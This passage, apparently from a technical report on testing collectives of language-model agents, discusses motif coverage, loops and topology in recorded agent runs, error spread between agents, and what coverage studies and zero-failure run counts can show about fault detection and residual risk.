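When two agents have the same role, swapping them changes nothing, which reduces the 54 arrangements to 30.

Adding runs never lowers this figure, and the order of the runs does not affect it. The denominator also stays the same under some changes in an open population. If another worker joins, the number of possible links grows but the number of motifs stays at 273. A new role does add motifs, and five roles give 1,205. Describing larger groups or recording more about each group increases the count faster. With three roles, there are 13,770 motifs for groups of four agents, and 8,748 for groups of three if each motif also records the order in which the links first came into use.

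The measure can be too easy to satisfy in a large collective. One hundred agents contain 161,700 groups of three, so a single busy run might produce nearly all 273 motifs. In a small workflow, most motifs are impossible. The airline's customer-service workflow has one agent in each of three roles, which leaves the 54 motifs with different roles. Only three of these can occur, because the question agent and seat agent deal only with the triage agent, one at a time. Even the best possible suite would therefore score 3 out of 273, or about 1%. The developer could use the declared handovers to exclude the impossible motifs, but would then learn little more than from measuring coverage of the handovers themselves.

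The figure also depends on how long the tester records before drawing the graph. If three agents all end up writing to one another, a graph of the whole run contains only the fully connected motif. Separate graphs for each minute might contain several other motifs.

Motif coverage is only an illustration here. Somebody may have tried it on agents, but it has no track record and is not an established adequacy criterion. *Automata from Agent Traces* (Cho, Cardenoso Fernandez and colleagues, 2026) counts motifs in recorded agent runs, but to describe behaviour, not to decide whether testing was sufficient. To justify developing motif coverage, we would need evidence that patterns of interaction are related to failure.

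### Loops in recorded runs

Cho and colleagues built graphs from twelve public datasets of agent runs. Each node is a kind of step, such as searching, editing or running code, and each edge means that one kind directly followed another. The graphs show what an agent does next, not whom it contacts. For eight datasets, they compared the number of loops, or returns to an earlier kind of step, in successful and failed runs. The last column below gives the probability that a randomly chosen failed run has more loops than a randomly chosen successful one, with ties counted as half. A value of 50% means that the number of loops carries no information about whether a run failed.

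| Dataset | Loops in successful runs | Loops in failed runs | Failed run has more |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-agent (programming) | 25.3 | 54.8 | 67% |
| SWE-smith (programming) | 43.6 | 60.7 | 65% |
| tau2-bench airline (customer service) | 17.1 | 21.5 | 66% |
| tau2-bench retail (customer service) | 20.3 | 21.0 | 54% |
| tau2-bench telecom (customer service) | 1.9 | 1.9 | 56% |
| GUI-Odyssey (phone apps) | 12.0 | 9.1 | 36% |
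| AgentNet (desktop programs) | 28.1 | 21.0 | 31% |
| WebArena (websites) | 9.9 | 6.4 | 29% |

Programming agents looped more when they failed, probably because they kept editing and rerunning code that did not work. Agents that navigate websites, phones or desktops looped less when they failed, and Cho and colleagues suggest that going back is a productive way to explore a complicated site. On these three datasets, a tester who treated loops as a warning sign for all agents would be wrong more often than right.

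Where loops do accompany failure, they may mostly reflect the length of the run. On SWE-agent, ranking runs by length alone places a failed run above a successful one 66% of the time, compared with 67% for loops. A fuller set of structural features reached 79%, so the structure of a run does contain information beyond its length.

None of this is direct evidence about motifs. Cho and colleagues report one set of motif counts per dataset and do not separate failed runs from successful ones. The one dataset on delegation between several agents, Who&When, contains only failed runs (184 of them), so it has no successful runs to compare them with.

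The tau2-bench results pose the biggest problem for a coverage measure. Successful and failed runs went through the same transitions between steps and differed only in how often they used them, so a measure that records only whether a transition occurred cannot distinguish them. On SWE-agent, the failed runs used 60 distinct transitions and the successful ones used 16, but there were about five times as many failed runs, which gave rare transitions more chances to appear.

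### Topology and failure

A collective's communication topology is the shape of its interaction graph, such as a chain or a star with a coordinator in the middle. *Know the Shape, Find the Fault* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) examines how topology relates to fourteen types of failure in 851 recorded runs. In ChatDev, where agents work in layers and pass results forward, agents withheld or ignored information unusually often. In Magentic, which has a central coordinator, they more often failed to verify the result. In MetaGPT, where agents post to a shared pool of messages, they more often strayed from the specification or contradicted themselves. Chance alone would be very unlikely to produce so strong an association (p = 1.2 × 10⁻⁷⁰).

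But each of these frameworks has only one topology, so the difference could equally come from its prompts, its tasks or its agents' roles. None of the 851 runs had a decentralised topology. Liu and colleagues also built 408 runs using four topologies in a single codebase, which could in principle separate the effect of topology from those other effects. They mainly used these runs to test whether their tool, MAScope, could identify the topology from the messages, which it did in 76.5% of cases. They describe the link between topology and failure types as qualitatively consistent across their datasets, but give no figures for these 408 runs.

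MAScope also uses topology to help a language model diagnose failures. A small model's score on the 851 runs rose from 0.173 to 0.350 (out of 1) when it was given the correct topology and a summary of the failures common in that topology. Some of this gain may come from knowing a particular framework's usual faults. On a separate set of runs with seeded faults, the score rose only from 0.304 to 0.321. These results are a reason to include topology among the factors a tester varies, but they give no particular reason to count patterns among three agents, because the topologies describe the whole collective.

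Niu, Shu and Zhao (2026), in *Reliability-Contagion Feasibility in LLM Multi-Agent Networks*, varied the links between agents while keeping the model and the tasks fixed. Six copies of Grok 4.3 answered 36 invented questions with two possible answers, and the researchers made one copy report a false answer to its neighbours. On average, 0.67 neighbours adopted the false answer at once when each agent had two neighbours, 1.33 when each had four, and 1.67 when each had five. In each case, one third of the neighbours who received the false answer adopted it.

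The one-third figure follows from the experiment's design. Each agent had a private source with a stated reliability between 0.74 and 0.90, and the false report had a stated reliability of 0.80. The model always accepted the more reliable source, so only the two agents whose sources were below 0.80 could be misled. The experiment therefore isolates one mechanism, in which extra links expose more agents to an error without making any agent more likely to accept an error it receives. In the 12 tasks that the researchers let run to the end, the falsehood reached 20% of the other agents when each had two neighbours, and 33% when each had four or five.

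Niu and colleagues also give a formula for how an error starts to spread. Let *q* be the probability that an agent exposed to the error adopts it, τ the expected number of exposures through each link, and *k* the number of neighbours each agent has. An agent in error then misleads on average

*R* = *q* × τ × *k*

others. The error tends to die out if *R* is below 1 and can spread if it is above 1. With *q* = 1/3 and τ = 0.12, *R* is 0.64 for 16 neighbours and 1.2 for 30. In simulations with 32 agents, the share of runs in which the error reached at least seven agents rose accordingly, from 4.6% to 19.6%.

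The result changes if each agent can send only a fixed amount, *b*, and divides it among its *k* neighbours. Then τ = *b*/*k*, so *R* = *q* × *b* for any number of neighbours. An error can therefore die out in one collective and spread in another with the same interaction graph, and so the same motifs, because the second collective's links carry more traffic.

A number calculated from the graph alone can even rank topologies in the wrong order. Parks and Alharthi (2026), in *Predictive Maps of Multi-Agent Reasoning*, used the spectral radius, which indicates how strongly a disturbance can grow as it passes around a network. It was 1 for a chain of agents and 10 for both a star and a mesh, so the chain should have accumulated the least error. But in 100 trials per topology, where agents had to update a small record twelve times, the chain accumulated the most, averaging 2,094, compared with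 1,241 for the mesh and 1,184 for the star.

This happened because each agent in the chain passed on its own small mistakes, whereas the star and the mesh combined several agents' answers at each step, which evened the mistakes out. The graph shows which agents are connected but not what they do with the messages they receive. Another number from the same graphs, the condition number, did correctly rank the three topologies by their sensitivity to a disturbed input. With only three topologies, though, a random ranking would be correct one time in six.

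### Measuring influence by removing an agent

An edge in the interaction graph may stand for a message that had no effect, and an agent may influence another without sending it a message. *SWARMFLAWFINDER* (Jung, Ahad and colleagues, 2022) measured influence directly in simulated drone swarms. Code coverage was of little use because a drone's control program repeats the same loop throughout a flight. A few tests therefore execute most of the code, and coverage barely changes between tests in which the swarm behaves very differently. The drones' exact positions were too sensitive a measure, since they differed even between repetitions of the same test.

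The researchers therefore compared each mission with versions of it from which they had removed one object, such as a drone, an obstacle or an intruding drone that they had added to disturb the swarm. Let Δᵢ be the distance between a drone's position in the original run and its position at the same moment without object *i*. The degree of causal contribution of that object is

Δᵢ / (Δ₁ + Δ₂ + … + Δₙ),

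where the sum covers all the objects removed in turn. If a drone would have been 3 metres away without the obstacle, 1 metre away without the intruder, and in the same place without the leader, their contributions are 75%, 25% and 0%.

These values are calculated for every drone throughout the mission and form a profile of who influenced whom and when. SwarmFlawFinder looks for new profiles of influence, whereas MASTest looks for runs that differ in behaviour. If a test produces a new profile, SwarmFlawFinder tries slight variations of that test. If the profile resembles an earlier one, it makes a large change to the test instead.

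The tool found 42 flaws in four swarm algorithms, and the developers confirmed all of them. With this guidance, it produced about 26% more failures in the same time than it did without it. In one algorithm, the profiles showed that followers did not influence the leader even when they were very close to it. The developers had omitted the necessary check because they expected the leader to fly ahead of the others.

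To get a denominator, Jung and colleagues placed the intruder at points 0.2 metres apart throughout the space and collected the resulting contribution values. Guided testing covered 63.5% of these values on average, and unguided testing covered 28.5%. This difference is expected, because guided testing searches for new values. A sweep of this kind is possible when the main thing to vary is an intruder's position in a simulator, but there is no comparable grid for the messages one agent might send another.

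In collectives of language-model agents, the method can reveal undeclared channels. If agent B acts differently when agent A is absent, A influenced B, perhaps through a shared file that nobody declared. But two runs of the same scenario can also differ by chance, so one comparison is not enough. With ten agents, ten runs without each agent and ten runs with all of them add up to 110 runs for a single scenario. The tester also needs to replace the distance in metres with another measure of how much two runs differ, and the choice of measure can hide a failure, as with the two calendars that showed different meeting times.

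Removing one agent at a time can miss influence as well. If two agents both warn a third about an error, removing either one changes nothing, because the other's warning still arrives. Both have a contribution of zero, although the third agent would have made the error if neither had warned it. Contributions are also shares, so they don't measure the size of an effect. If only one object affects a drone, its contribution is 100% whether it moves the drone by a centimetre or by ten metres.

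### One ring or two

A complete and accurate list of motifs leaves out how they fit together. Suppose 12 agents form a directed ring, each passing messages to the next. Any three consecutive agents form a chain, so the ring contains 12 chains of three and no other connected three-agent motif. If the same agents instead form two separate rings of six, each ring contains six chains, for the same total of 12. Every three-agent pattern has the same count in both cases, including those that leave an agent unconnected.

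A message that every agent passes on can reach all 12 agents in the single ring but only six in the divided one. A false claim or harmful instruction could therefore do twice as much damage in the single ring, but counting three-node motifs doesn't show this difference. Labelling the agents by role may not show it either. If planner, worker and checker repeat in that order around each ring, both collectives have the same labelled motifs and score 3 out of 273.

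Larger motifs eventually show the difference, but only at six nodes, where a ring of six first appears as its own pattern. There are 1,530,843 connected directed patterns of six nodes, even without distinguishing roles. It is far simpler to calculate from the whole graph how many agents a message from each agent could reach, and to report that number alongside any motif coverage.

Motifs also omit what the messages contain. In the meeting experiment by Chugh and colleagues, each agent kept its conversations either separate or in one shared context. If the assistants' agents did not contact one another, the interaction graph was the same star in both configurations. Every connected group of three consisted of the professor's agent and two assistants' agents, with messages in both directions. Motif coverage would therefore have been identical, although with seven assistants only the shared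 context led to an agreed meeting.

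## Does higher coverage mean that more faults are found?

A coverage figure can miss a failure, as in the meeting experiment, and still be useful on average. A tester comparing two suites wants to know whether the one with higher coverage is likely to find more faults. Researchers have studied this question for decades in ordinary programs and since 2017 in neural networks. There is hardly any evidence for agent collectives, so these older results are the best available guide.

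A test cannot reveal a fault in program code that it never executes, so part of the link between coverage and fault detection is certain. Researchers disagree about how much more a tester can learn from coverage.

### Programs and the size of the suite

Larger test suites usually cover more code and find more faults, so coverage might seem to predict fault detection when both merely reflect the number of tests. Inozemtseva and Holmes (2014), in *Coverage Is Not Strongly Correlated with Test Suite Effectiveness*, tried to separate the effect of coverage from that of suite size. They took five Java programs of 80,000 to 724,000 lines and the tests their developers wrote. They drew 1,000 random suites of 3 tests from each program's tests, 1,000 of 10, 1,000 of 30 and so on, making 31,000 suites in total. They then measured each suite's coverage and the share of mutants it caught.

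To compare the two rankings they used Kendall's τ. It takes every pair of suites and subtracts the share of pairs that the two measures rank in opposite orders from the share that they rank in the same order. A τ of 1 means that the suite with higher coverage always caught more, and a τ of 0 means that coverage was no better than a coin toss. At 0.5, the rankings agree on 75% of pairs. With suites of all sizes mixed together, statement coverage did well:

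| Program | τ, all mutants | τ, only mutants in code the suite executed |
|---|---|---|
| Apache POI | 0.94 | 0.75 |
| Closure Compiler | 0.95 | 0.83 |
| HSQLDB | 0.81 | −0.35 |
| JFreeChart | 0.91 | 0.50 |
| Joda Time | 0.85 | 0.80 |

The last column shows whether suites with higher coverage also catch a larger share of the mutants in the code they reach. Suppose suite A reaches 50% of the code and catches 80% of the mutants there, while suite B reaches 60% and catches 70%. If the mutants are evenly spread, A catches 40% of all mutants and B catches 42%, but B catches more only because it reaches more code. In HSQLDB, the suites with the highest coverage ran a lot of code but missed many of the mutants in it.

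When Inozemtseva and Holmes compared only suites with the same number of tests, the correlations always fell. For Joda Time, they dropped to roughly zero. For Apache POI, τ for all mutants fell from 0.94 to between 0.46 and 0.85, so coverage still ranked 73% to 93% of pairs of suites correctly. In general, the correlation was moderate for all mutants and low for mutants in executed code. Stricter kinds of coverage did no better than statement coverage because they ranked the suites in almost the same order. Inozemtseva and Holmes recommend using coverage to find poorly tested parts of a program, but not as a quality target.

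Inozemtseva and Holmes used random test suites that rarely reached very high coverage, and some earlier studies had found a relationship between coverage and fault detection only at very high coverage. They reply that a relationship that starts at 90% coverage would be of little use to most developers, who never reach that level.

### Why holding size fixed can mislead

Chen, Gopinath, Holmes and colleagues (2020), in *Revisiting the Relationship Between Fault Detection, Test Adequacy Criteria, and Test Set Size*, reject holding test suite size fixed. Developers write a test when they notice an untested branch, rather than aiming for a set number of tests. Each such test raises the coverage, the size of the suite and the chance of finding a fault together, so comparing suites of equal size removes part of the effect being measured. If coverage and size always rose in step, fixing the size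 would leave no differences in coverage to study.

They also point out a statistical trap in studies that ask whether a suite finds one particular fault. Let *p* be the probability that a suite finds it. If the suites' scores follow a bell curve, the correlation between score and detection cannot exceed

*r*ₘₐₓ = φ(*z*) / √(*p*(1 − *p*)),

where *z* is the point on a standard bell curve with a share *p* of the area above it, and φ(*z*) is the height of the curve there. The limit is 0.80 if half of the suites find the fault, 0.58 if 90% do, and 0.27 if 99% do. A perfect predictor can therefore look weak when the fault is very easy or very hard to find.

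One fault in the Closure Compiler shows how suite size affects the correlation between coverage and fault detection. Of the 6,068 tests, 23 detect the fault, so a random tenth of the tests has a 91% chance of including at least one of these. Chen and colleagues scored test suites by the mutants they caught and correlated this score with detection of the real fault. The correlation was 0.70 when suite size varied freely, but 0.45 for suites with 5% of the tests and 0.12 for suites with 20%. It was so low at 20% mainly because almost every suite of that size detected the fault.

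Inozemtseva and Holmes ranked suites by the share of thousands of mutants they caught, rather than by a yes-or-no result, so this limit does not apply directly to their results. Their results are still open to the objection that developers never aim for a fixed number of tests.

Chen and colleagues also ran an experiment closer to how testers work. For each of 231 real faults in Java programs, they drew tests at random and kept only those that covered something new. The resulting suites found the fault more often than random suites of the same size. Until the suites reached full coverage, choosing tests by coverage worked at least as well as choosing them by the mutants they caught. After that, adding tests that caught new mutants worked best.

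These results are compatible with those of 2014. Choosing tests for the new code they reach works better than choosing them at random, but when comparing randomly chosen suites, somewhat higher coverage may mean little. The evidence therefore supports using coverage to pick the next test more strongly than using it to judge a finished suite.

### Tests written by language models

Language models increasingly write the tests for the code in an agent's harness. Zhao, Zhou and Cohen (2026) repeated the earlier analyses for such tests in *Do Coverage and Mutation Scores of LLM-Generated Test Suites Correlate with Their Effectiveness?* They had 11 models, two of them in two modes, write tests for 318 Java methods with known bugs. For each method, each model wrote one suite from the corrected version and another from the buggy version, for a total of 8,268 suites with 101,123 tests. A suite detected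 the bug if at least one of its tests passed on the corrected version and failed on the buggy one.

When the models had seen the corrected code, those whose tests had higher average branch coverage detected more bugs (*r* = 0.861). The correlation was almost the same when Zhao and colleagues limited every suite to five or ten tests, but it fell to 0.679 with three. The number of tests by itself was only weakly related to detection. Suite size varied in Zhao's study because some methods need more tests than others, whereas Inozemtseva and Holmes set the sizes themselves.

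Within a single model, the correlation was typically below 0.2. This is weaker evidence against coverage than it sounds. For each data point, Zhao and colleagues drew 100 methods at random and pooled their suites. Each model had written only one suite per method from the corrected code, so two data points differed mainly in which methods they included. The comparison therefore does not show what would happen if a tester extended one method's suite to cover more.

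The strong correlation across models could plausibly arise even if coverage itself does little to help find faults. A more capable model may write tests that reach more code and also be better at working out what the code should return. The study has only 13 data points, which is too few to separate these effects.

When the models had seen the buggy code, coverage was only weakly related to fault detection, both within and between models. In one case, a method for comparing text wrongly treated "abc" as different from the same letters stored in another type of text object. A model that saw this method wrote a test that required the wrong result, so the test executed the fault and passed because of it. Testers of agent collectives run the same risk if a language model derives the oracle from the behaviour of the system under test.

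### A million fuzzing sessions

Fuzzing runs a program on many automatically generated inputs to make it crash. Many fuzzers keep the inputs that reach new code, so they depend on coverage being a useful guide. Shirai, Nourry and colleagues (2025) examined about 1.12 million sessions from 878 open-source projects that use Google's free fuzzing service in *Large-Scale Empirical Analysis of Continuous Fuzzing*. They could match 5,465 bug reports to coverage data for the same version of the code.

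| Change in coverage during the session | Sessions that found a bug | Sessions that found none |
|---|---|---|
| Increase | 51.6% | 20.6% |
| No change | 20.5% | 61.0% |
| Decrease | 27.9% | 18.4% |

Fuzzing sessions that found a bug were two and a half times as likely to have raised coverage, but also one and a half times as likely to have lowered it. This is probably because developers kept changing the programs between sessions. New code can contain new bugs, and it changes the coverage figure whether or not the fuzzer reaches it. In one project, the number of executed lines stayed nearly constant for years while the program grew, so coverage fell steadily.

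The study therefore can't show whether reaching more code caused the fuzzers to find more bugs. It does show that a change in coverage is hard to interpret while the system is still being developed, and agent collectives change whenever someone replaces a model or edits a prompt.

### The precedent of neural networks

Neuron coverage is the closest precedent for applying coverage to a new kind of system. A neural network is made of many small units, called neurons, that each turn their inputs into a single number. Neuron coverage, introduced in 2017 with the testing tool DeepXplore, is the share of neurons whose output exceeds a chosen threshold on at least one test.

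Suppose a network has four neurons and the threshold is 0.5. One image produces the outputs 0.9, 0.2, 0.1 and 0.4, and another produces 0.7, 0.8, 0.3 and 0.1. Two of the four neurons exceed the threshold for at least one image, so coverage is 50%. With a threshold of 0.25, coverage for the same two images would be 100%.

Neuron coverage has a fixed denominator and never falls when tests are added, so it has the form of a proper coverage measure. But it lacks the one certain link between code coverage and faults, which is that a branch no test executes cannot affect any test's result. A neuron whose output stays below the threshold usually still passes that output on, so it can contribute to a wrong answer without counting as covered.

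Dong, Liu and colleagues (2019), in *There is Limited Correlation between Coverage and Robustness for Deep Neural Networks*, tested whether networks with higher coverage were more robust, meaning better able to give the same answer when an image changes slightly. They trained 25 image classifiers and attacked each with three methods that alter images slightly to provoke wrong answers. They then retrained each classifier on the altered images from each attack, for a total of 100 networks including the originals. Across these networks, eight kinds of coverage had only a limited correlation with robustness, and raising coverage did not help improve it.

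Robustness is a property of the network, so this result doesn't directly measure how many faults a test suite finds. The result still matters because developers usually repair a network by retraining it on the tests it failed. If tests with high coverage don't lead to a better network, raising coverage brings little benefit.

Other researchers studied faults more directly. According to Kim and colleagues, Harel and colleagues found that raising neuron coverage could make test inputs less natural and could even coincide with detecting fewer faults. In 2023, Zohreh Aghababaeyan and colleagues compared coverage with the diversity of images in a test set. One of their diversity measures was a much better guide to faults than any of the coverage criteria.

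The paper that introduced Neural Coverage, the variance-based score that can fall when tests are added, reported that it outperformed the older criteria. Part of the evidence was a ranking of test sets that the paper treated as obviously correct. For instance, it assumed that an ordinary set of test images is stronger than a set of images altered so slightly that the network's answers stay the same. Kim and colleagues tested both kinds of set on 101 mutants that imitate typical developer mistakes. The ordinary images caught 44 mutants and the altered ones 46. This difference is too small to show that the altered set is better, but it casts doubt on the assumed ranking.

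In 2026 researchers still disagreed about what counts as a fault in a neural network. Kim and colleagues observe that most evaluations had counted only deliberately altered inputs that fool the network, although developers also care about coding errors, badly chosen training settings and ordinary wrong answers. They recommend judging each coverage criterion by how it responds to real or seeded faults of many kinds, but no comprehensive collection of real faults existed yet. Researchers had thus spent nine years proposing criteria without agreeing on how to tell which ones worked, and people who design measures for agent collectives could easily do the same.

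Some candidate metrics for collectives, such as coverage of declared handovers, resemble code coverage because a run that never uses a handover cannot reveal a fault in it. Entropy and diversity scores have no such link to faults, so they are closer to neuron coverage.

### Selecting tests without a coverage measure

A tester who mainly wants to find failures can ignore coverage and look for a signal of failure instead. For teams that learn from a shared reward, DisQ, a method by Gross and colleagues, uses disagreement between the agents' Q-values, which are their estimates of total reward. For each starting state, it adds up the differences between all pairs of agents. If three agents' estimates are 10, 12 and 17, the differences are 2, 7 and 5, which add up to 14. The tester sets a threshold from 25 trial runs and then runs only the starting states whose total exceeds it, about one in ten.

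Gross and colleagues added DisQ to two existing search methods. Random search draws starting states at random. Genetic search takes the two starting states with the lowest rewards, combines their features, makes small random changes and repeats the process. They gave each method 1,000 runs and repeated every experiment 25 times. A run counted as a failure if its reward was at or below the 5th percentile of rewards under random search, so about 5% of random search runs count as failures by design. The agents either shared one network or each had their own.

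| Task | Random | Random with DisQ | Genetic | Genetic with DisQ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Speaker guides listener, separate networks | 5.0% | 11.4% | 10.8% | 22.7% |
| Speaker guides listener, shared network | 5.0% | 10.9% | 8.0% | 18.2% |
| Two agents cover landmarks, separate networks | 5.0% | 8.5% | 15.0% | 20.3% |
| Three agents cover landmarks, shared network | 5.0% | 3.4% | 20.7% | 5.9% |
| Knight and wizard fight zombies, shared network | 5.2% | 4.6% | 5.7% | 5.2% |

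The percentages are shares of the runs that each method carried out. DisQ skips most candidates, so it can have a higher failure rate and still find fewer failures. With two agents and separate networks, genetic search with DisQ found 812 failures in 4,001 runs, while genetic search alone found 3,751 in 24,999. DisQ is better if running the agents takes a lot of time or computation, and genetic search alone is better if runs take little of either and the tester wants as many failures as possible.

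DisQ made the search for failures less effective in the landmark task with three agents and a shared network. It lowered the failure rate of random search and cut that of genetic search from 20.7% to 5.9%. In the zombie game it had no useful effect. The agents' starting positions explain only 0.4% of the variation in reward there, compared with 7.0% in the landmark task with two agents, so a method that considers only the start has little information to use. DisQ can also fail when the agents' training is incomplete. In the landmark task, when agents with a shared network had completed a tenth of their training, random search with DisQ produced failures in 2.7% of runs, about half the normal rate. The agents' Q-values were still poor estimates, so disagreement between them was not a useful signal.

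A low reward may mean that one agent played badly rather than that the agents failed to coordinate. Gross and colleagues checked how often agents collided in the two-agent landmark task. With separate networks, collisions occurred in 47.6% of the failed runs and 21.7% of the others. With a shared network, the figures were 22.1% and 15.9%. Coordination problems were therefore more common in failed runs than in other runs, but many failed runs had no collision. The study did not sort the failures by type, so the 812 failures could come from many faults or from a few.

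DisQ works in several of these tasks even though it does not measure how much of the system the tests have exercised. It also does not support a claim that testing was sufficient, because a tester who follows it runs only starting states with a large disagreement. In the zombie game, about nine out of ten failures began in states with less disagreement.

### A study that would test a measure for collectives

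To show that a coverage measure for collectives is useful, researchers would have to do what Inozemtseva and Holmes and Chen and colleagues did for programs. No such study seems to exist yet for collectives of language-model agents. It could proceed as follows:

1. Choose several collectives with different structures. For each, write a large pool of scenarios and fix one oracle.
2. Seed interaction faults, one at a time. One fault might drop a confirmation, another might deliver a message to the wrong agent, and another might give two agents conflicting instructions about who makes the final decision.
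3. Run every scenario several times without any seeded fault and several times with each fault, and store the records.
4. Draw thousands of suites from the stored runs, all with the same cost in computing time or in text processed by the models.
5. Calculate each suite's coverage and count how many distinct faults it caught.

The runs in step 3 account for nearly all of the machine time. With 200 scenarios, 20 faults and five repetitions, each collective needs 200 × 21 × 5 = 21,000 runs. At ten minutes a run, this takes 3,500 hours on one machine, or 35 hours on 100 machines. Drawing suites from the stored records then takes almost no time, so the same data can be used to compare many measures.

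MAS-FIRE, a framework from February 2026 for injecting faults into multi-agent systems, could supply faults for step 2. It would help that other people chose these faults, because researchers who invent the faults for testing their own measure can easily favour it without meaning to.

The analysis should include two comparisons, because they can give different answers. The first tests whether, among random suites with the same testing budget, those with higher coverage catch more faults. The second tests whether a suite built to raise coverage catches more faults than a random suite with the same budget. A positive result in only the second comparison would justify using the coverage measure to generate tests, but not to judge a finished suite.

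It is better to match test suites by cost than by number of runs, since one run may involve three messages and another three hundred. Chen and colleagues also recommend measuring the cost of tests directly. Researchers should still check that coverage predicts faults better than the number of messages does. In the study by Cho and colleagues, the length of a programming agent's run predicted failure almost as well as the loops in it did.

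Researchers should also analyze each collective separately. Pooling the results could produce a correlation that doesn't exist within any one collective, for example if one collective is both easy to cover and easy to break. Similarly, the strong correlation across language models nearly vanished within each model.

A seeded fault that every suite catches, or that none does, cannot help distinguish good suites from bad ones. Hawkins and Alexander had this problem when both of their methods found all seven faults in their simulated car. The most informative faults are those that about half of the suites catch, and the limit that Chen and colleagues describe is also highest for these faults.

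Collectives also fail without any seeded fault, so a single failed run proves little. A suite should get credit for catching a fault only if its scenarios fail clearly more often with the fault than without it. If a collective fails in 10% of runs normally and in 30% with the fault, detecting that difference takes about 62 runs of each version by the usual statistical standards (a 5% risk of a false alarm and an 80% chance of noticing a real difference). Smaller suites are possible only if the oracle can trace a failure to its cause.

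A seeded fault can also change the coverage figure. If the fault drops a message, its link disappears from the interaction graph, and a suite that triggers the fault therefore scores lower. Researchers could avoid this by measuring coverage on fault-free runs and counting detected faults on faulty ones. But testers in practice have only the faulty system, so a measure that predicts fault detection well only when computed on fault-free runs would be of limited use to them. Researchers should therefore report coverage from both kinds of run.

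### What seeded faults cannot represent

A researcher who seeds a fault has to choose a place for it, such as a prompt, a message or a handover rule. Some emergent failures have no such place. When several agents drain a shared reserve, each may be doing exactly what its developer intended. A researcher can shrink the reserve or add more agents, but this changes the scenario without putting a defect in any component. Undeclared channels are just as hard to seed, because the researcher must already have thought of the channel. Failures that build up slowly, such as a message whose meaning drifts a little each time an agent passes it on, are also likely to be missed if the injected faults act in a single step.

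Seeded faults can also favour whichever measure counts the things they break. If every fault disables one declared handover, handover coverage will predict detection almost automatically, while a diversity score may look useless. The result could be reversed if the faults appear only when many agents are busy at once. The study would therefore need faults from several sources, including real ones. For Java, Chen and colleagues and Zhao and colleagues both used Defects4J, a public collection of real bugs that stores each buggy program with its corrected version. A similar collection for collectives would have to preserve the exact models, prompts and tools involved in each failure, which is difficult when a provider withdraws the model.

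## What do many runs without a failure show?

A tester with no trustworthy coverage measure can still run the collective many times and count the failures. If there are none, the result supports a claim about residual risk, which is the probability that the next run after testing stops will fail or do something not yet seen. The tester doesn't need a list of items to cover to make this claim, but the test runs must resemble real use.

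### The rule of three

Let *p* be the probability that a run fails. If the runs are independent, all *n* of them pass with probability (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The larger *p* is, the more surprising a clean record becomes, and by convention a result counts as surprising if it had less than a 5% chance of occurring. The largest failure probability that is still compatible with the record therefore satisfies

(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05.

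Taking logarithms gives *n* × ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. For small *p*, ln(1 − *p*) is almost exactly −*p*, so

*p* ≈ 3/*n*.

This is the rule of three. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues recommend it in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (1995) for surgeons who have operated on more than 30 patients and report that they have never had a particular complication.

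After 1,000 runs without a failure, the upper limit on the failure probability is 0.3%. A collective with exactly that probability would fail about 300 times in 100,000 runs of real use, but one tester in twenty would see no failure in 1,000 test runs.

The 300 failures are an upper limit, not a forecast. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* warns that 95% limits can backfire when people reuse them in predictions or decisions. A forecast also requires an assumption about which failure probabilities were plausible before testing. If the tester considered all values from 0 to 100% equally likely, the chance that the next run fails is 1/(*n* + 2). That is about 0.1%, or about 100 failures in 100,000 runs. Another common assumption for representing ignorance gives about 50.

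One failure in the 1,000 runs raises the limit from 0.3% to about 0.47%. If the developer then repairs the fault, the tester cannot delete the failed run and keep the other 999. Littlewood and Strigini (1993) point out in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* that a repair can introduce a new fault, and that only a long period of running without failure gives confidence that it did not. Strictly, the count starts again from zero, as it does after a change of model or prompt.

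The table shows how many clean runs each limit requires, and how long they take on 100 machines at ten minutes a run.

| Failure probability to rule out | Clean runs needed | Time on 100 machines |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 300 | 30 minutes |
| 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 | 5 hours |
| 1 in 10,000 | 30,000 | 2 days |
| 1 in a million | 3 million | 7 months |
| 1 in a billion | 3 billion | 570 years |

### Why testing can't establish very low failure rates

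Littlewood and Strigini show where limits as strict as one in a billion come from. Civil aircraft have to keep catastrophic failures below one in a billion per hour of operation. Even at that rate, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft has about a 10% chance of at least one such failure in 30 years. The same reasoning applies to a collective that will run 100,000 times. For a 90% chance that none of those runs fails, its failure probability must be below about one in 950,000 per run. Showing this by the rule of three takes 2.8 million runs without a failure, 28 times as many as the collective will carry out in use.

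Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, calculated how long it would take to see a failure in a system allowed a one-in-a-billion chance of failing per ten-hour mission. A tester would wait 10 billion hours on average, or 1.14 million years, to see one failure. With 10,000 copies running at once, the wait would still be 114 years.

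Testing faster than real time helps only in special cases. If a system receives one input a month and each test takes a tenth of a second, Butler and Finelli's formula gives a testing time of 16 days. But if each test takes ten minutes, as a run of a collective easily can, the testing time rises to about 260 years.

Butler and Finelli also considered extrapolating from the improvement each repair brings. In one program from an earlier experiment, the failure probability per input fell from 98% to 0.08% over six stages of repair. If the trend continued, programmers would have to remove 23 bugs to reach the required level, and finding the last one would take 340,000 years.

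Littlewood and Strigini put the problem in terms of what an observer may believe. Someone who starts without any opinion about the failure rate and sees *t*₀ hours without a failure should give the system a probability of

*t*₀ / (*t*₀ + *t*)

of surviving another *t* hours. For *t* = *t*₀ this is one half. Counting in runs instead of hours, 1,000 clean runs give an even chance that the next 1,000 will also be clean, and only a 1% chance that the next 100,000 will be. An observer can be more confident only by having good reasons for confidence before the test, such as a record of similar products. Littlewood and Strigini found that these reasons, when stated formally, add much less than engineers tend to assume.

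Testing each part separately and multiplying the failure rates can reduce the number of runs needed, but only if the parts fail independently. If a worker agent makes an error in 1% of runs and a checking agent misses 1% of errors, an error should get through in one run out of 10,000, provided the checker's misses have nothing to do with how hard the case was. In the experiments that Littlewood and Strigini cite, separate teams wrote versions of the same program, and the versions failed together more often than they would have if their failures were independent, partly because some inputs are hard for everybody. Two agents that run on the same model probably share even more weaknesses. To find out how often they fail together, the tester has to run them together, which takes as many runs as before.

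These arguments concern very strong claims. In workshop slides, Strigini (2025) recalls that Littlewood used to ask how Airbus had turned its requirement of a one-in-a-billion chance of catastrophe per flight into a claimed fact. Strigini adds that a similar but more modest claim can sometimes be proved right. If the worst outcome of a failed run is that somebody has to rebook a meeting, 1,000 runs without a failure may well be enough.

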